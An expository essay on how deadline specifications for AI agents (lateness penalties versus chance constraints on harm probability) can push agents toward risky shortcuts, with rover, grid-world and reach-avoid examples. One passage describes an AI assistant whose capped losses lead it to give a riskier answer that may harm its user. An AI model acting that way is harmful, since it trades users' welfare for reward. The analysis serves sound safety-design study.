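# Deadlines for AI agents: penalties for lateness compared with limits on the probability of harm

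## What it means to give an agent a deadline

A deadline is the time by which an agent must finish a task. Whoever sets one must also choose its form, such as a deduction from the agent's score for lateness or a required probability of being on time. For example, a solar-powered rover might have to reach shelter before sunset. If it arrives after dark, it spends a cold night on a low battery and loses the next day's work to recharging. Driving faster over rougher ground saves time but makes a collision more likely. The rover therefore needs a form of deadline that gets it to shelter on time without making it drive recklessly.

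The choice matters largely because the rover's designers do not know how long each drive will take. *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2013) explains that driving time depends on how much the wheels slip and sink, which varies with the slope, the roughness of the terrain and the soil. It cites an estimate that failed plans left the rover of the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission idle for 40% to 75% of its time. At the Moon's south pole, long shadows add to the problem. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) plans drives for a solar-powered rover that is halted by random faults but must still end its trip at a "safe haven" by a set time and with enough energy. The paper points out that there is always some small probability of enough faults in the dark to drain the battery,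 however large it is. No plan for such a rover is certain to succeed, so an instruction to it has to take probabilities into account.

### Policies, rewards and limits

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and receives a reward. In the lunar model of Lamarre and colleagues, a state records the rover's location, the time, the battery charge and the next scientific target. The rover can drive to one of eight neighbouring cells on a map, wait, or take a measurement. The randomness comes from faults. If they occur at an average rate of α per kilometre, the rover drives x kilometres without a fault with probability e^(−αx). At an average of one fault every five kilometres, the rover has about an 18% chance of at least one fault in each kilometre it drives.

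A state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. For a task with a deadline, this includes the time left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small game called Queue of Cars. A vehicle sits behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but each attempt carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the trip.

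With a hundred steps left, a vehicle that stays in the queue is almost certain to get out in time, while one that constantly overtakes ends up in a collision about 65% of the time. With nine steps left, staying in the queue gets the vehicle out in time once in 512 tries, and constant overtaking does so about 13% of the time. Overtaking is then a shortcut, meaning a way of working that lowers the probability of lateness but raises the probability of harm. An agent that cannot observe how much time is left cannot tell the two situations apart, so it can only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position in the queue.

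A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every situation. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines it as a mapping from states to the probabilities of selecting each action, so the choice between actions may be random.

The agent aims to maximize the average total of its numerical rewards. This average, called the expected value, is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability, or E[X] = Σ pᵢxᵢ. Bresina and colleagues give an example with two plans for a Mars rover. The cautious plan takes a high-resolution photograph and always earns 10 points. The ambitious plan tries to collect spectral images and earns 0 points at worst, 100 at best and 32 on average. A planner that maximizes expected value picks the ambitious plan, even though it sometimes earns nothing, whereas one that guards against the worst case picks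 the cautious plan.

A penalty is a negative reward attached to an event. Suppose a designer deducts L points whenever the completion time T exceeds the deadline d. The agent then loses L × P(T > d) points on average. For example, if the penalty is 10 points and the probability of lateness is 20%, the agent loses 2 points on average. Similarly, with a harm penalty of H points, it loses H × P(harm) on average. Harm here means any bad outcome that a shortcut makes more likely, such as a crash, a lost rover or a broken rule.

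A chance constraint puts no price on the event. It requires that the event's probability stay at or below a stated number, the risk limit, and leaves the agent to collect as much reward as it can within that bound:

maximize E[reward] subject to P(harm) ≤ 2%, for example.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) define the risk of a policy as the probability that it leads into an "error state". They look for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays under a threshold that the user picks. In one of their examples, a chemical plant, the reward is the plant's yield and the error state is an explosion. Risk in this sense does not depend on how much the yield varies from day to day, so a policy with very steady returns can still have a high probability of ending in an error state.

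Penalties and limits can apply to the same events because a probability can be written as an expected value. If a run scores 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it does not, the average score is the probability of harm. Geibel and Wysotzki use this identity to treat risk as a second running total that the agent keeps alongside its reward.

### Three instructions that sound alike

"Finish as soon as possible", "finish by d" and "finish by d with probability at least 90%" are three different problems for a planning program, though they can sound like the same instruction in ordinary speech.

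The first instruction is to minimize the average completion time, E[T], and it includes no deadline. Sutton and Barto describe a common way to give this instruction to a robot in a maze, which is to give it a reward of −1 for every time step before it escapes. The rewards add up to minus the escape time, so the robot with the highest expected reward has the lowest average escape time. Saving a minute adds the same reward whether the robot would otherwise have escaped an hour before a deadline or an hour after it.

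An agent told to finish by time d doesn't have to finish as early as possible. *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system of two states, A and B, in which the agent has two steps to get from one to the other. A policy that moves immediately and a policy that waits one step before moving both meet the deadline, though only the first finishes as soon as possible. Under the paper's definition, a reward fits a deadline if every policy that meets the deadline earns the same total from any given starting point.

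Many learning systems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step that passes. At a factor of 0.99, a reward for arriving at step 50 is worth about 61% of its undiscounted value, and the same reward at step 100 about 37%. A designer who meant to reward punctuality can therefore end up rewarding hurry without noticing.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, if any policy is sure to meet the deadline, the fastest one meets it too. But their proof is for systems in which each action has one known result. When travel times are random, the policy that is fastest on average can miss a deadline that another policy is sure to meet. Suppose the rover must arrive before sunset, which is 60 minutes away. A ridge road takes 40 minutes four times in five, and 90 minutes when the rover meets soft sand. A valley road always takes 55. The ridge road averages 50 minutes,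 so a rover told to arrive "as soon as possible" takes it and is late 20% of the time, although the valley road would always get it there before sunset.

Transport researchers call the second kind of problem stochastic on-time arrival. *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks* (2018) contrasts it with minimising expected travel time, and gives the example of travellers with a flight to catch, who care more about a high probability of being on time than about a short average journey.

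Where no policy is certain to be on time, "finish by d" cannot be a flat requirement. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the highest probability of success, that is, they maximize P(T ≤ d). A fixed lateness penalty gives the same instruction if nothing else earns or costs reward: the policy that loses least from L × P(T > d) is the one that is late least often, whatever the size of L. (The size begins to matter once the agent has something else to gain or lose.)

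The third instruction, P(T ≤ d) ≥ 0.9, is a chance constraint on lateness with a risk limit of 10%. A policy that is on time 91% of the time and one that is on time 99% of the time satisfy it equally, whereas under "finish by d" the second would be better. To choose between them, the agent needs a further aim, such as doing more science on the way. If no policy reaches 90%, the instruction is infeasible.

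Engineers who verify computer systems keep these requirements apart as a matter of routine. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker list among their sample properties an expected time of 10 milliseconds for one protocol and, for another, a probability of at least 90% that a video frame arrives within 5 milliseconds. PRISM, a program that computes such quantities for models with random outcomes, has a separate notation for each:

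| Instruction | Formula | In PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Finish as soon as possible | minimize E[T] | `Rmin=? [ F "shelter" ]` |
| Finish by d | maximize P(T ≤ d) | `Pmax=? [ F<=d "shelter" ]` |
| Finish by d with probability at least 90% | P(T ≤ d) ≥ 0.9 | `P>=0.9 [ F<=d "shelter" ]` |

PRISM's manual states in *Reward-based properties* that the expected time to reach a goal counts as infinite if the probability of ever reaching it is less than 1. Any route on which the rover might be lost for good therefore has an infinite expected time, so "as soon as possible" cannot rank two such routes. *The P operator*, also in the manual, explains that when the agent has choices, the line in the last row is true only if every possible policy meets the bound. Someone instructing a rover needs just one policy that does. To find out whether one exists, they can compute the highest achievable probability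 with the query in the second row and compare it with 0.9.

None of the three instructions mentions harm, so a rover that reaches the shelter on time but with a smashed camera has complied with all of them.

### Three routes to the shelter

The following example uses invented numbers to compare instructions that do take account of harm. The rover can take a careful route around the rough ground, a shortcut straight across it, or a middle route that crosses only part of it.

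| Route | Late | Harm | On time and unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% |
| Middle | 15% | 2% | 83% |
| Shortcut | 2% | 5% | 93% |

Harm here is a collision that damages an instrument but does not delay the rover. No drive ends both late and with damage, so the last column is 100% minus the other two. In 1,000 drives, the careful route produces 200 late arrivals and one damaged rover, while the shortcut produces 20 late arrivals and 50 damaged rovers. The middle route produces 150 late arrivals and 20 damaged rovers, which makes it much less safe than the careful route and only modestly more punctual.

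A policy can also choose between routes at random, so the rover has more options than these three rows. If it takes the careful route half the time and the shortcut the other half, it is late on 11% of drives and causes harm on 2.55%.

### Four basic specifications

A designer can attach a penalty or a limit to either of the two quantities, lateness and harm, which gives four basic specifications:

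| | Penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | deduct L when T > d | P(T > d) ≤ risk limit |
| Harm | deduct H when harm occurs | P(harm) ≤ risk limit |

The designer must supply a different kind of number for each column. L and H are amounts of reward, so setting H means deciding how many punctual arrivals or scientific measurements a damaged rover is worth. A risk limit is a probability, so setting one means deciding how often damage is tolerable. All four entries count events regardless of severity, so a rover one minute late counts the same as one that arrives at midnight, and a scratched lens counts the same as a lost rover. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in a stated worst share of outcomes, is one way to account for severity.

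Designers can also combine entries from the table by penalizing one quantity and limiting the other, or by limiting both. The lunar planner of Lamarre and colleagues uses a single limit, on the probability of mission failure. Its rover earns one point for each scientific target it visits. The mission fails if the rover ends the trip outside the safe region, after the time limit, or without enough energy to survive, so lateness and loss count as the same event. That makes sense in a dark crater, where a late rover may well be lost. On the three routes to the shelter, lateness and loss are separate events, so the designer has to specify which of them the limit covers.

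## How a penalty for lateness makes shortcuts pay

When a designer penalizes both lateness and harm, the rover's average loss on each route is P(late) × L + P(harm) × H.

| Route | Average loss | With L = 2, H = 10 | With L = 3, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.20L + 0.001H | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Middle | 0.15L + 0.02H | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Shortcut | 0.02L + 0.05H | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The shortcut has a lower expected penalty than the careful route when 0.02L + 0.05H < 0.20L + 0.001H, which simplifies to H < (0.18 / 0.049)L, or about 3.67L. The shortcut lowers the probability of arriving late by 18 percentage points and raises the probability of damage by 4.9 points, so an agent minimizing the expected penalty takes it unless the penalty for damage is at least about 3.67 times the penalty for lateness.

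Suppose the designer starts with H at 10 and L at 2. The rover takes the careful route and is late on one drive in five. The designer thinks this is too often and raises L to 3, and the rover switches to the shortcut. Raising L by half has multiplied harm fifty-fold, though the designer never touched the price of harm. The switch comes at an L of about 2.72, and below that the rover's behaviour doesn't change at all, so a designer who raises the penalty in small steps gets no warning. (The rover never takes the middle route, because taking the shortcut on one drive in three and the careful route on the others is both safer and more punctual.)

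### A cost per step, a single penalty and a growing penalty

A designer can instead deduct c points for every time step until the agent finishes, for an average loss of c × E[T]. Or the penalty can start at the deadline and grow by k points per minute, for an average loss of k × E[max(T − d, 0)]. Scheduling researchers call the overrun, max(T − d, 0), the task's tardiness.

Two roads show how these penalties differ when sunset is 60 minutes away. The ridge road takes 40 minutes four times in five and 90 minutes otherwise, while the valley road always takes 55 minutes. Now suppose that loose gravel slows the valley road to 61 minutes on some days.

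| Penalty | Ridge road | Valley road, 55 minutes | Valley road, 61 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c for each minute of driving | 50c | 55c | 61c |
| L once, if late | 0.2L | 0 | L |
| k for each minute late | 6k | 0 | k |

If every minute of driving is penalized, the rover takes the ridge road every day. Under either the single or the growing penalty for lateness, it takes the valley road on a normal day. On a gravel day, the valley road would make it one minute late. Under the single penalty, it would be certain to lose L there, so it takes the ridge road, where it has an 80% chance of losing nothing but could be half an hour late. Under the growing penalty, it takes the valley road and arrives one minute late. The choices differ because the single penalty jumps from zero to L after the sixtieth minute. If the ridge road is also rougher, the rover risks its instruments to avoid being one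 minute late.

Current systems use all of these penalty shapes. *TempoNet* (2026) presents a learned scheduler for real-time computing that earns a reward for each completed job and a negative reward for each missed deadline. It describes the negative reward as a "soft constraint" that approximates a hard requirement. *Topology-Aware and Highly Generalizable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Retrieval* (2025) uses a penalty that grows with lateness to train an agent that fetches items from a storage system. At each decision, the agent's reward falls by the tardiness added since the previous decision. These penalties add up to the total tardiness, and they make it easier for the agent to learn which decisions caused the delay. But the agent also earns a bonus of 100 if nothing is late, so its total reward still drops sharply at the first late minute.

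Some designers combine different kinds of penalty. *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026) schedules drone logistics using a reward that subtracts a set amount for every missed deadline and includes a "living" cost. Two of its stated aims, finishing tasks as early as possible and strictly avoiding deadline failures, can conflict.

### Step costs in a textbook grid world

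The standard illustration of a penalty per step comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. An agent starts in the bottom left-hand corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. The exit in the top right-hand corner is worth +1, and the exit just below it is worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, so an agent that walks past the −1 exit may slip into it.

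Russell and Norvig leave the exits alone and vary only the reward for each step:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Take no risk of the −1 exit at all |
| −0.04 | Mostly cautious: take the long way round |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to +1, past the −1 exit |
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |

In the first row, an agent on the square beside the −1 exit walks into the wall on purpose, because that move can only slip up or down, never into the exit. It needs five attempts on average to get away. In the last row, the penalty for each step is so large that the agent will walk into the −1 exit to avoid taking more steps.

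The important square is the third one along the bottom row, where the agent can reach +1 in three moves by going up past the −1 exit, or in seven by going back around the wall. Allowing for slips, the policy for a step reward of −0.04 takes 8.4 moves on average from this square and ends in the −1 exit 2.6% of the time. The shortest-way policy averages 3.8 moves and ends there 13.5% of the time. Gao (2021) points out in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lecture notes on the same grid, that the −0.04 policy is conservative but not the most conservative one available.

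These figures give a threshold like the rover's. The shortest way saves 4.6 moves but adds 10.9 percentage points to the probability of the −1 exit. Ending there instead of at +1 lowers the score by 2 points, so the extra risk lowers the average score by about 0.22 points. Dividing this by 4.6 gives a break-even penalty of about 0.048 per step, above which the shortest way scores better on average. A designer who doubles the penalty from 0.04 to 0.08 per step to make the agent faster would therefore make it about five times as likely to end in the −1 exit from this square.

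### Why an agent running late gambles

Russell and Norvig also describe what happens on the same square when the agent has a fixed number of moves left. With a hundred moves, it has plenty of time for the safe route, but with three it can reach the +1 exit only by going straight up past the −1 exit. It then succeeds 51% of the time (0.8³) and ends up in the −1 exit at least 8% of the time.

The general reason is that when the average outcome is too late, an agent is on time only when things go unusually well, and a more variable plan goes unusually well more often. If completion times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability of being on time is

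P(T ≤ d) = Φ((d − mean) / sd),

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the deadline is 10 hours away. A steady plan takes 11 hours on average with a standard deviation of 1 hour, so its probability of success is Φ(−1), or 16%. An erratic plan takes 12 hours on average with a standard deviation of 4 hours. Its probability of success is Φ(−0.5), or 31%, so it is nearly twice as likely to be on time although it is slower on average.

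If the deadline moves to 13 hours, the steady plan succeeds 98% of the time and the erratic one 60%. The two are equally likely to succeed at a deadline of 10 hours and 40 minutes. With any shorter deadline, an agent that maximizes only its chance of finishing on time picks the erratic plan. In the formula, dividing d − mean by a larger standard deviation brings the result closer to zero. This raises the probability of success when the mean is later than the deadline, because d − mean is then negative, and lowers it when the mean is earlier.

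The formula contains no penalty, so an agent told only to maximize P(T ≤ d) gambles in the same way. Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, found this pattern in statistical testing. They treat a test as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with one dollar and stakes money on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. At the usual 5% level, the analyst rejects the hypothesis if the bettor's wealth reaches 20 dollars. The number of observations is limited, so the analyst tries to maximize the probability of reaching 20 dollars before they run out.

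With no deadline, a natural choice is the Kelly bet, which makes the logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible on average. Taga and colleagues prove that a bettor who is roughly on schedule, with many observations still to come, should not stray far from it. They also give conditions under which a bettor who has fallen behind does better with larger bets, and one who is ahead does better with smaller ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets are at even odds, the Kelly bet is to stake 20% of one's wealth on heads. A bettor who has $12, needs $20 and has one toss left would end with at most $14.40 by making the Kelly bet, and so would certainly miss the target. Staking $8 instead reaches the target 60% of the time and leaves $4 otherwise.

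A penalty that grows with lateness removes much of this incentive. With a 10-hour deadline, the steady plan is 1.08 hours late on average and the erratic plan 2.79 (counting punctual runs as zero), so an agent penalized for each hour of lateness chooses the steady plan.

### The last step before the deadline

This example shows when an agent does better by gambling and how the penalty for harm affects that. The agent has one step left before its deadline. Careful work completes one unit of the task. A gamble completes two units with probability 0.5, completes none with probability 0.4, and crashes with probability 0.1. The agent receives a penalty of L for unfinished work at the deadline, or K instead if it crashes.

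| Units left | Loss from careful work | Average loss from the gamble | The agent gambles if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.4L + 0.1K | Never |
| Two | L | 0.4L + 0.1K | K < 6L |
| Three | L | 0.9L + 0.1K | K < L |

With one unit left, careful work is certain to finish the task, so the agent has nothing to gain from gambling. With two units left, careful work is certain to fail, so the agent gambles unless a crash costs at least six times as much as lateness. With three units left, even a successful gamble leaves one unit undone, so the agent will be late either way. If a crash costs three times as much as lateness (K = 3L), the agent therefore gambles with two units left but works carefully with one or three. A developer who tested the agent only when it was well ahead of schedule or too far behind to finish would never see it gamble.

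In the last row, if K is less than L, the agent gambles with three units left even though it can't finish, because the penalty for crashing is smaller than the penalty for lateness. This happens only because a crashed agent receives K *instead of* L. If the designer applies both penalties to a crash, the agent never gambles with three units left, and with two it gambles only if K < 5L.

The designer can also penalize the agent for the amount of work left over. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) includes such a penalty, which is zero for a finished job and increases with the work remaining at the deadline. Suppose the penalty is k for each leftover unit, plus K if there is a crash. The gamble completes one unit on average, the same as careful work, but the risk of a crash adds 0.1K to the expected penalty. With two units left, the expected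 penalty is k for careful work and k + 0.1K for the gamble. The gamble is never worth taking, however much work is left. The same paper includes a penalty for effort spent on jobs that then miss their deadlines. If that penalty is large, it can bring back some of the incentive to gamble on finishing.

### Rewards that treat all punctual arrivals alike

Most of these examples assume that the agent already knows its best policy. An agent that has to learn it by trial and error needs more frequent feedback than a single reward at the deadline. A designer might reward the agent for each step closer to the goal, but if those rewards are discounted, the agent again has a reason to hurry.

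At the 2024 IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium, Liu and colleagues presented a reward designed to avoid this. It gives the agent points for progress toward the goal and 10 points on arrival, then subtracts the progress points over the remaining time. Suppose the goal is three steps away and the deadline is five steps away. An agent that sets off at once gets 1, 1 and 10, then loses 1 in each of the two remaining steps, for a total of 10. An agent that first waits for two steps gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, then 10 − 2 = 8 on arrival, also for a total of 10. The agent's state has to include the rewards it has already received as well as the time left.

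In the version used for the guarantees, a successful run ends with a total of 10 and a failed run with −10. The average total is therefore 20 × P(success) − 10, so the policy with the highest average total is also the one most likely to succeed. If training finds a policy whose average total is within 1 point of the best possible, its probability of success is within 5 percentage points of the best possible.

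Liu and colleagues tested the reward on a simulated electric motor that had to turn to a target position without entering a forbidden set of states. They compared it with a reward based on distance and with one based on signal temporal logic, a formal language for timed requirements. The signal temporal logic reward, as they implemented it, encourages finishing early. The table gives the percentage of test runs that succeeded.

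| Deadline (steps) | Liu and colleagues' reward | Temporal logic reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| 30 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 16.0% |

The advantage of Liu and colleagues' reward over the temporal logic reward shrinks from about ten percentage points to almost nothing as the deadline gets longer. They explain that an agent that hurries is unlikely to miss a long deadline. In a second test, on controlling the orientation of a rigid body such as a satellite, their reward led by 62.7% to 54.0% at the shortest deadline and by 97.2% to 93.8% at the longest.

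The reward removes the incentive to arrive earlier than necessary, but it does little to discourage shortcuts. Liu and colleagues treat a collision as exactly as bad as a missed deadline, so H equals L. That is far below the threshold of 3.67L for the three routes to the shelter, so the rover would take the shortcut, damaging an instrument on 50 drives in 1,000. Their success rate also counts both collisions and missed deadlines as failures, so the 13.5% of runs in which the motor failed at the shortest deadline could be mostly late arrivals or mostly collisions.

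Later work on such "reach-avoid" problems, in which an agent must reach a target without entering a forbidden region, is mostly about how to compute the probability of success. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) show that adding the remaining time to the state turns this probability into an ordinary sum of rewards, which standard learning algorithms can maximize. A run gets credit only for reaching the target in time, so a collision again counts the same as running out of time. They call the policies that maximize this probability "maximally safe". Of the three routes, the shortcut is the maximally safe one in this sense, with a 93% chance of getting the rover home unharmed and on time.

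*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the penalty for failure with a required probability of reaching the goal safely, and minimizes cost among the policies that meet it. This is a chance constraint, but it still combines lateness and harm into a single kind of failure. If a designer required the rover to arrive on time and unharmed on at least 90% of drives, the rover would have to take the shortcut on most of them.

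### Agents with too little to lose

Another weakness of harm penalties is that they can deter an agent only if it can lose the points. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent must stop when its budget reaches zero. This is a version of the "survival bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs and must avoid ruin.

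In one example, a player starts with $1 and picks a silver or gold coin each round. Silver always pays $1. Gold is equally likely to pay $10 or lose $10, so it pays nothing on average. With one round left, a player with $1 finishes with $2 by choosing silver. Choosing gold leaves the player with either $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, because the player can lose only the $1 they have. With three rounds left, the player finishes with an average of about $6.88 by starting with gold and $6.50 by starting with silver. With ten rounds left, silver is the better start because going broke would mean missing nine rounds of safe income.

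Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a small budget ignores how bad the bad outcomes are when little time is left, but with a long time left it can become cautious and give up reward to avoid running out of budget. An agent with a large enough budget maximizes its average reward. The results assume that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly.

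The first of these cases matters most for deadlines because it means a larger harm penalty may have no effect. Another of their examples is an AI assistant whose user will leave if their satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 point of satisfaction. A moderate answer adds 10 points 90% of the time and otherwise subtracts 20. A very detailed answer adds 10 points 95% of the time and otherwise subtracts 100. The moderate answer is best on average, with 7 points against 4.5 for the detailed one. But if satisfaction is at 10 and one round remains, either answer can lose the assistant at most 10 points. The average is then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer. Changing the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000 would not change this choice, although the user may be harmed by the result.

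Economists call a cap on an agent's losses limited liability, and a rover's designer can create one by accident. Suppose the software never lets the score for a drive fall below −L, perhaps to keep training stable. Any harm penalty H larger than L then counts as L, and the rover takes the shortcut however large the designer makes H. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest raising the reward for the safe action instead, which works if that action's possible outcomes don't overlap with those of the risky one. For the assistant, this means a larger reward for asking for detail. A longer horizon also helps, because the agent then has future rewards to protect.

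### The case for penalties

Penalties produce the right trade-off if they match the actual harm and the agent incurs them. Suppose damage to a rover's instrument is as bad as three late arrivals. Over 1,000 drives, the careful route is then as bad as 203 late arrivals (200 late, plus three for the one damaged rover), and the shortcut is as bad as 170. A designer who objects to the 50 damaged rovers must think damage is worse than three late arrivals. If it is as bad as five, the totals are 205 and 270, and the rover takes the careful route without another rule.

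The penalties don't have to be exact, either. A designer who believes that damage is ten times as bad as lateness can overestimate or underestimate that ratio by a factor of two without changing the rover's choice. The fifty-fold jump is a danger only for designers who set H near 3.67L.

However, this threshold applies only to one set of routes on one kind of day. Suppose soft ground closes the middle route and makes the rover late on 90% of careful drives, while the shortcut stays as it was. The threshold rises from 3.67L to about 18L, so a rover with H = 10L, which previously avoided the shortcut, now takes it. Defenders of penalties can reply that it should, because the careful route has become nearly useless and the designer said that damage was only ten times as bad as lateness. This is a good reply if the designer set H by working out the real cost of repairs and lost days. But if the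 designer raised H until the rover avoided the shortcut in tests, H reflects the conditions of those tests and is a poor guide to unusual days.

A designer can also make the penalty less abrupt, for example by having it grow with lateness. Without an upper limit, though, a small chance of a very long delay can outweigh any fixed H. A cap prevents this, but if it is too low, an agent that already expects the full penalty has little reason to avoid further delay. In the example with a 10-hour deadline, suppose the penalty is k per hour late and stops growing after two hours. The average penalty is then 1.00k for the steady plan and 1.20k for the erratic plan, so the agent still chooses the steady plan. If the penalty stops growing after one hour, the averages are 0.68k and 0.65k, and the agent goes back to the erratic plan.

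A cap on the total penalty for lateness limits the harm that the agent will risk to be on time. If the cap is C, a shortcut can reduce the penalty by at most C. An agent with no other rewards at stake will therefore never choose a policy whose probability of harm exceeds that of the safest available policy by more than C/H. A single penalty is already capped, with C = L. To keep the extra probability of harm within two percentage points on every kind of day, the designer then needs an H of at least 50 times L.

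## What a chance constraint limits, and where to put it

A designer who wants to keep the probability of harm below 2% can state that limit directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. This approach grew out of a problem about heating oil, and Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced it under its current name in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

*Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studied how an oil company should schedule production when demand depends on the weather. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the team first treated the weather as an opponent in a game. The resulting plans assumed an enemy that foresees every move and always does its worst, which seemed a poor description of weather. The company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had a policy of meeting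 all demand, but some winters would bring more demand than it could supply, and the team found that this had already happened several times. They therefore wanted to express a policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time".

Their solution was a requirement of the form

P(event) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk limit. The event can be lateness, harm or anything else that has a probability.

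### A deadline with a margin

If completion times follow a normal distribution, a limit on lateness becomes a rule about a plan's average and its spread. The probability of being on time is Φ((d − mean) / sd), so P(T > d) ≤ δ holds when

Φ((d − mean) / sd) ≥ 1 − δ

(d − mean) / sd ≥ z

mean + z·sd ≤ d.

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For a 5% limit, z is 1.645, so the plan's average finishing time must be at least 1.645 standard deviations before the deadline. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* derive the same form for any weighted sum of normally distributed quantities.

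The table applies the rule to the steady plan (11 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1) and the erratic plan (12 hours, with a standard deviation of 4).

| Limit on lateness | z | Earliest deadline the steady plan can meet | Earliest deadline the erratic plan can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.326 | 13.3 hours | 21.3 hours |
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.6 hours | 18.6 hours |
| 50% | 0 | 11.0 hours | 12.0 hours |
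| 80% | −0.842 | 10.2 hours | 8.6 hours |

Variance counts against a plan when the limit is below 50%, because z is positive, and in its favour when the limit is above 50%, because z is negative. The erratic plan is an hour slower on average, so it can meet an earlier deadline than the steady one only if the limit is above 63%.

No designer would start with an 80% limit on the probability of lateness, but one can get close to it by gradually loosening a stricter limit. Suppose the deadline is 10 hours away and neither plan meets a 5% limit. If the designer loosens the limit until a plan passes, the erratic plan passes first, at 69%, because the steady plan passes only at 84%.

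*Optimal Route Planning under Uncertainty* (Nikolova, Brand and Karger, 2006) describes the same effect for a driver who sets out close to a deadline. *Stochastic Shortest Paths Via Quasi-convex Maximization* (Nikolova, Kelner and colleagues, 2006) shows that it holds for whole road networks with normally distributed travel times. Once every route's average time exceeds the deadline, the probability of arriving on time increases with the route's variance.

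### Limiting lateness, harm or both

The three routes to the shelter show how much depends on which event the designer limits. Suppose the rover must commit to one route. (If it can choose at random, it has more options.)

| Requirement | Careful: 20% late, 0.1% harm | Middle: 15% late, 2% harm | Shortcut: 2% late, 5% harm | Rover takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness at most 10% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Shortcut |
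| Harm at most 2%, then least lateness | Passes | Passes | Fails | Middle |
| Both limits | Fails | Fails | Fails | No route |

If the only constraint is a 10% limit on the probability of lateness, the rover has to take the shortcut, which has a 5% probability of harm. No harm penalty, however large, changes this, because no other route meets the limit. When lateness carried a penalty instead, a harm penalty more than 3.67 times the lateness penalty kept the rover off the shortcut. A limit on lateness can therefore lead to more reckless behaviour than a penalty for it.

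Loosening the 10% limit on lateness and having the rover pick the least harmful route that meets it would not always keep the probability of harm low. With a 20% limit, the careful route passes on an ordinary day, and the probability of harm stays at 0.1%. But when soft ground closes the middle route and makes 90% of careful drives late, only the shortcut meets the limit, so the probability of harm rises to 5% although the designer has changed nothing. A 2% limit on harm would protect the rover in these conditions by keeping it on the careful route, where it would usually be late. Lateness may cause serious problems, but it does not damage the rover.

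An agent can have one limit on the probability of lateness and another on the probability of harm, if some policy meets both. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small automated aircraft carrying passengers from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passengers want to reach a scenic area within 30 time units, spend 5 to 10 there, and finish the flight within 60. They accept a 1% probability of failing to achieve these goals, but only a 0.0001% probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone, which is a limit 10,000 times as strict.

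Ono and colleagues argue that a large penalty for harm cannot guarantee a bound on its probability. An agent uses the penalty to compare the available policies, so the penalty cannot reduce the risk below that of the safest one. If every route to the shelter carried at least a 4% probability of harm and the rover had to choose one, even an enormous penalty could not bring that probability below 4%. With a 2% limit, the rover would find that no route was acceptable.

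### A number that people can check

A risk limit is easier to understand than a penalty. A passenger can judge a one-in-a-million chance of flying into a storm without knowing how the planner calculates rewards, but a penalty of H = 10 is meaningless without the rest of the reward function.

People can also check whether a system meets its limit by counting how often harm occurs. If the true probability of harm were 2% per drive, a rover would complete 149 drives in a row without damage less than 5% of the time. A run that long is therefore fairly good evidence that the rover meets a 2% limit. For a limit of one in a million per flight, the same test would take about three million flights without an accident. Most developers can't run such a test, so they have to rely on a model of what might go wrong.

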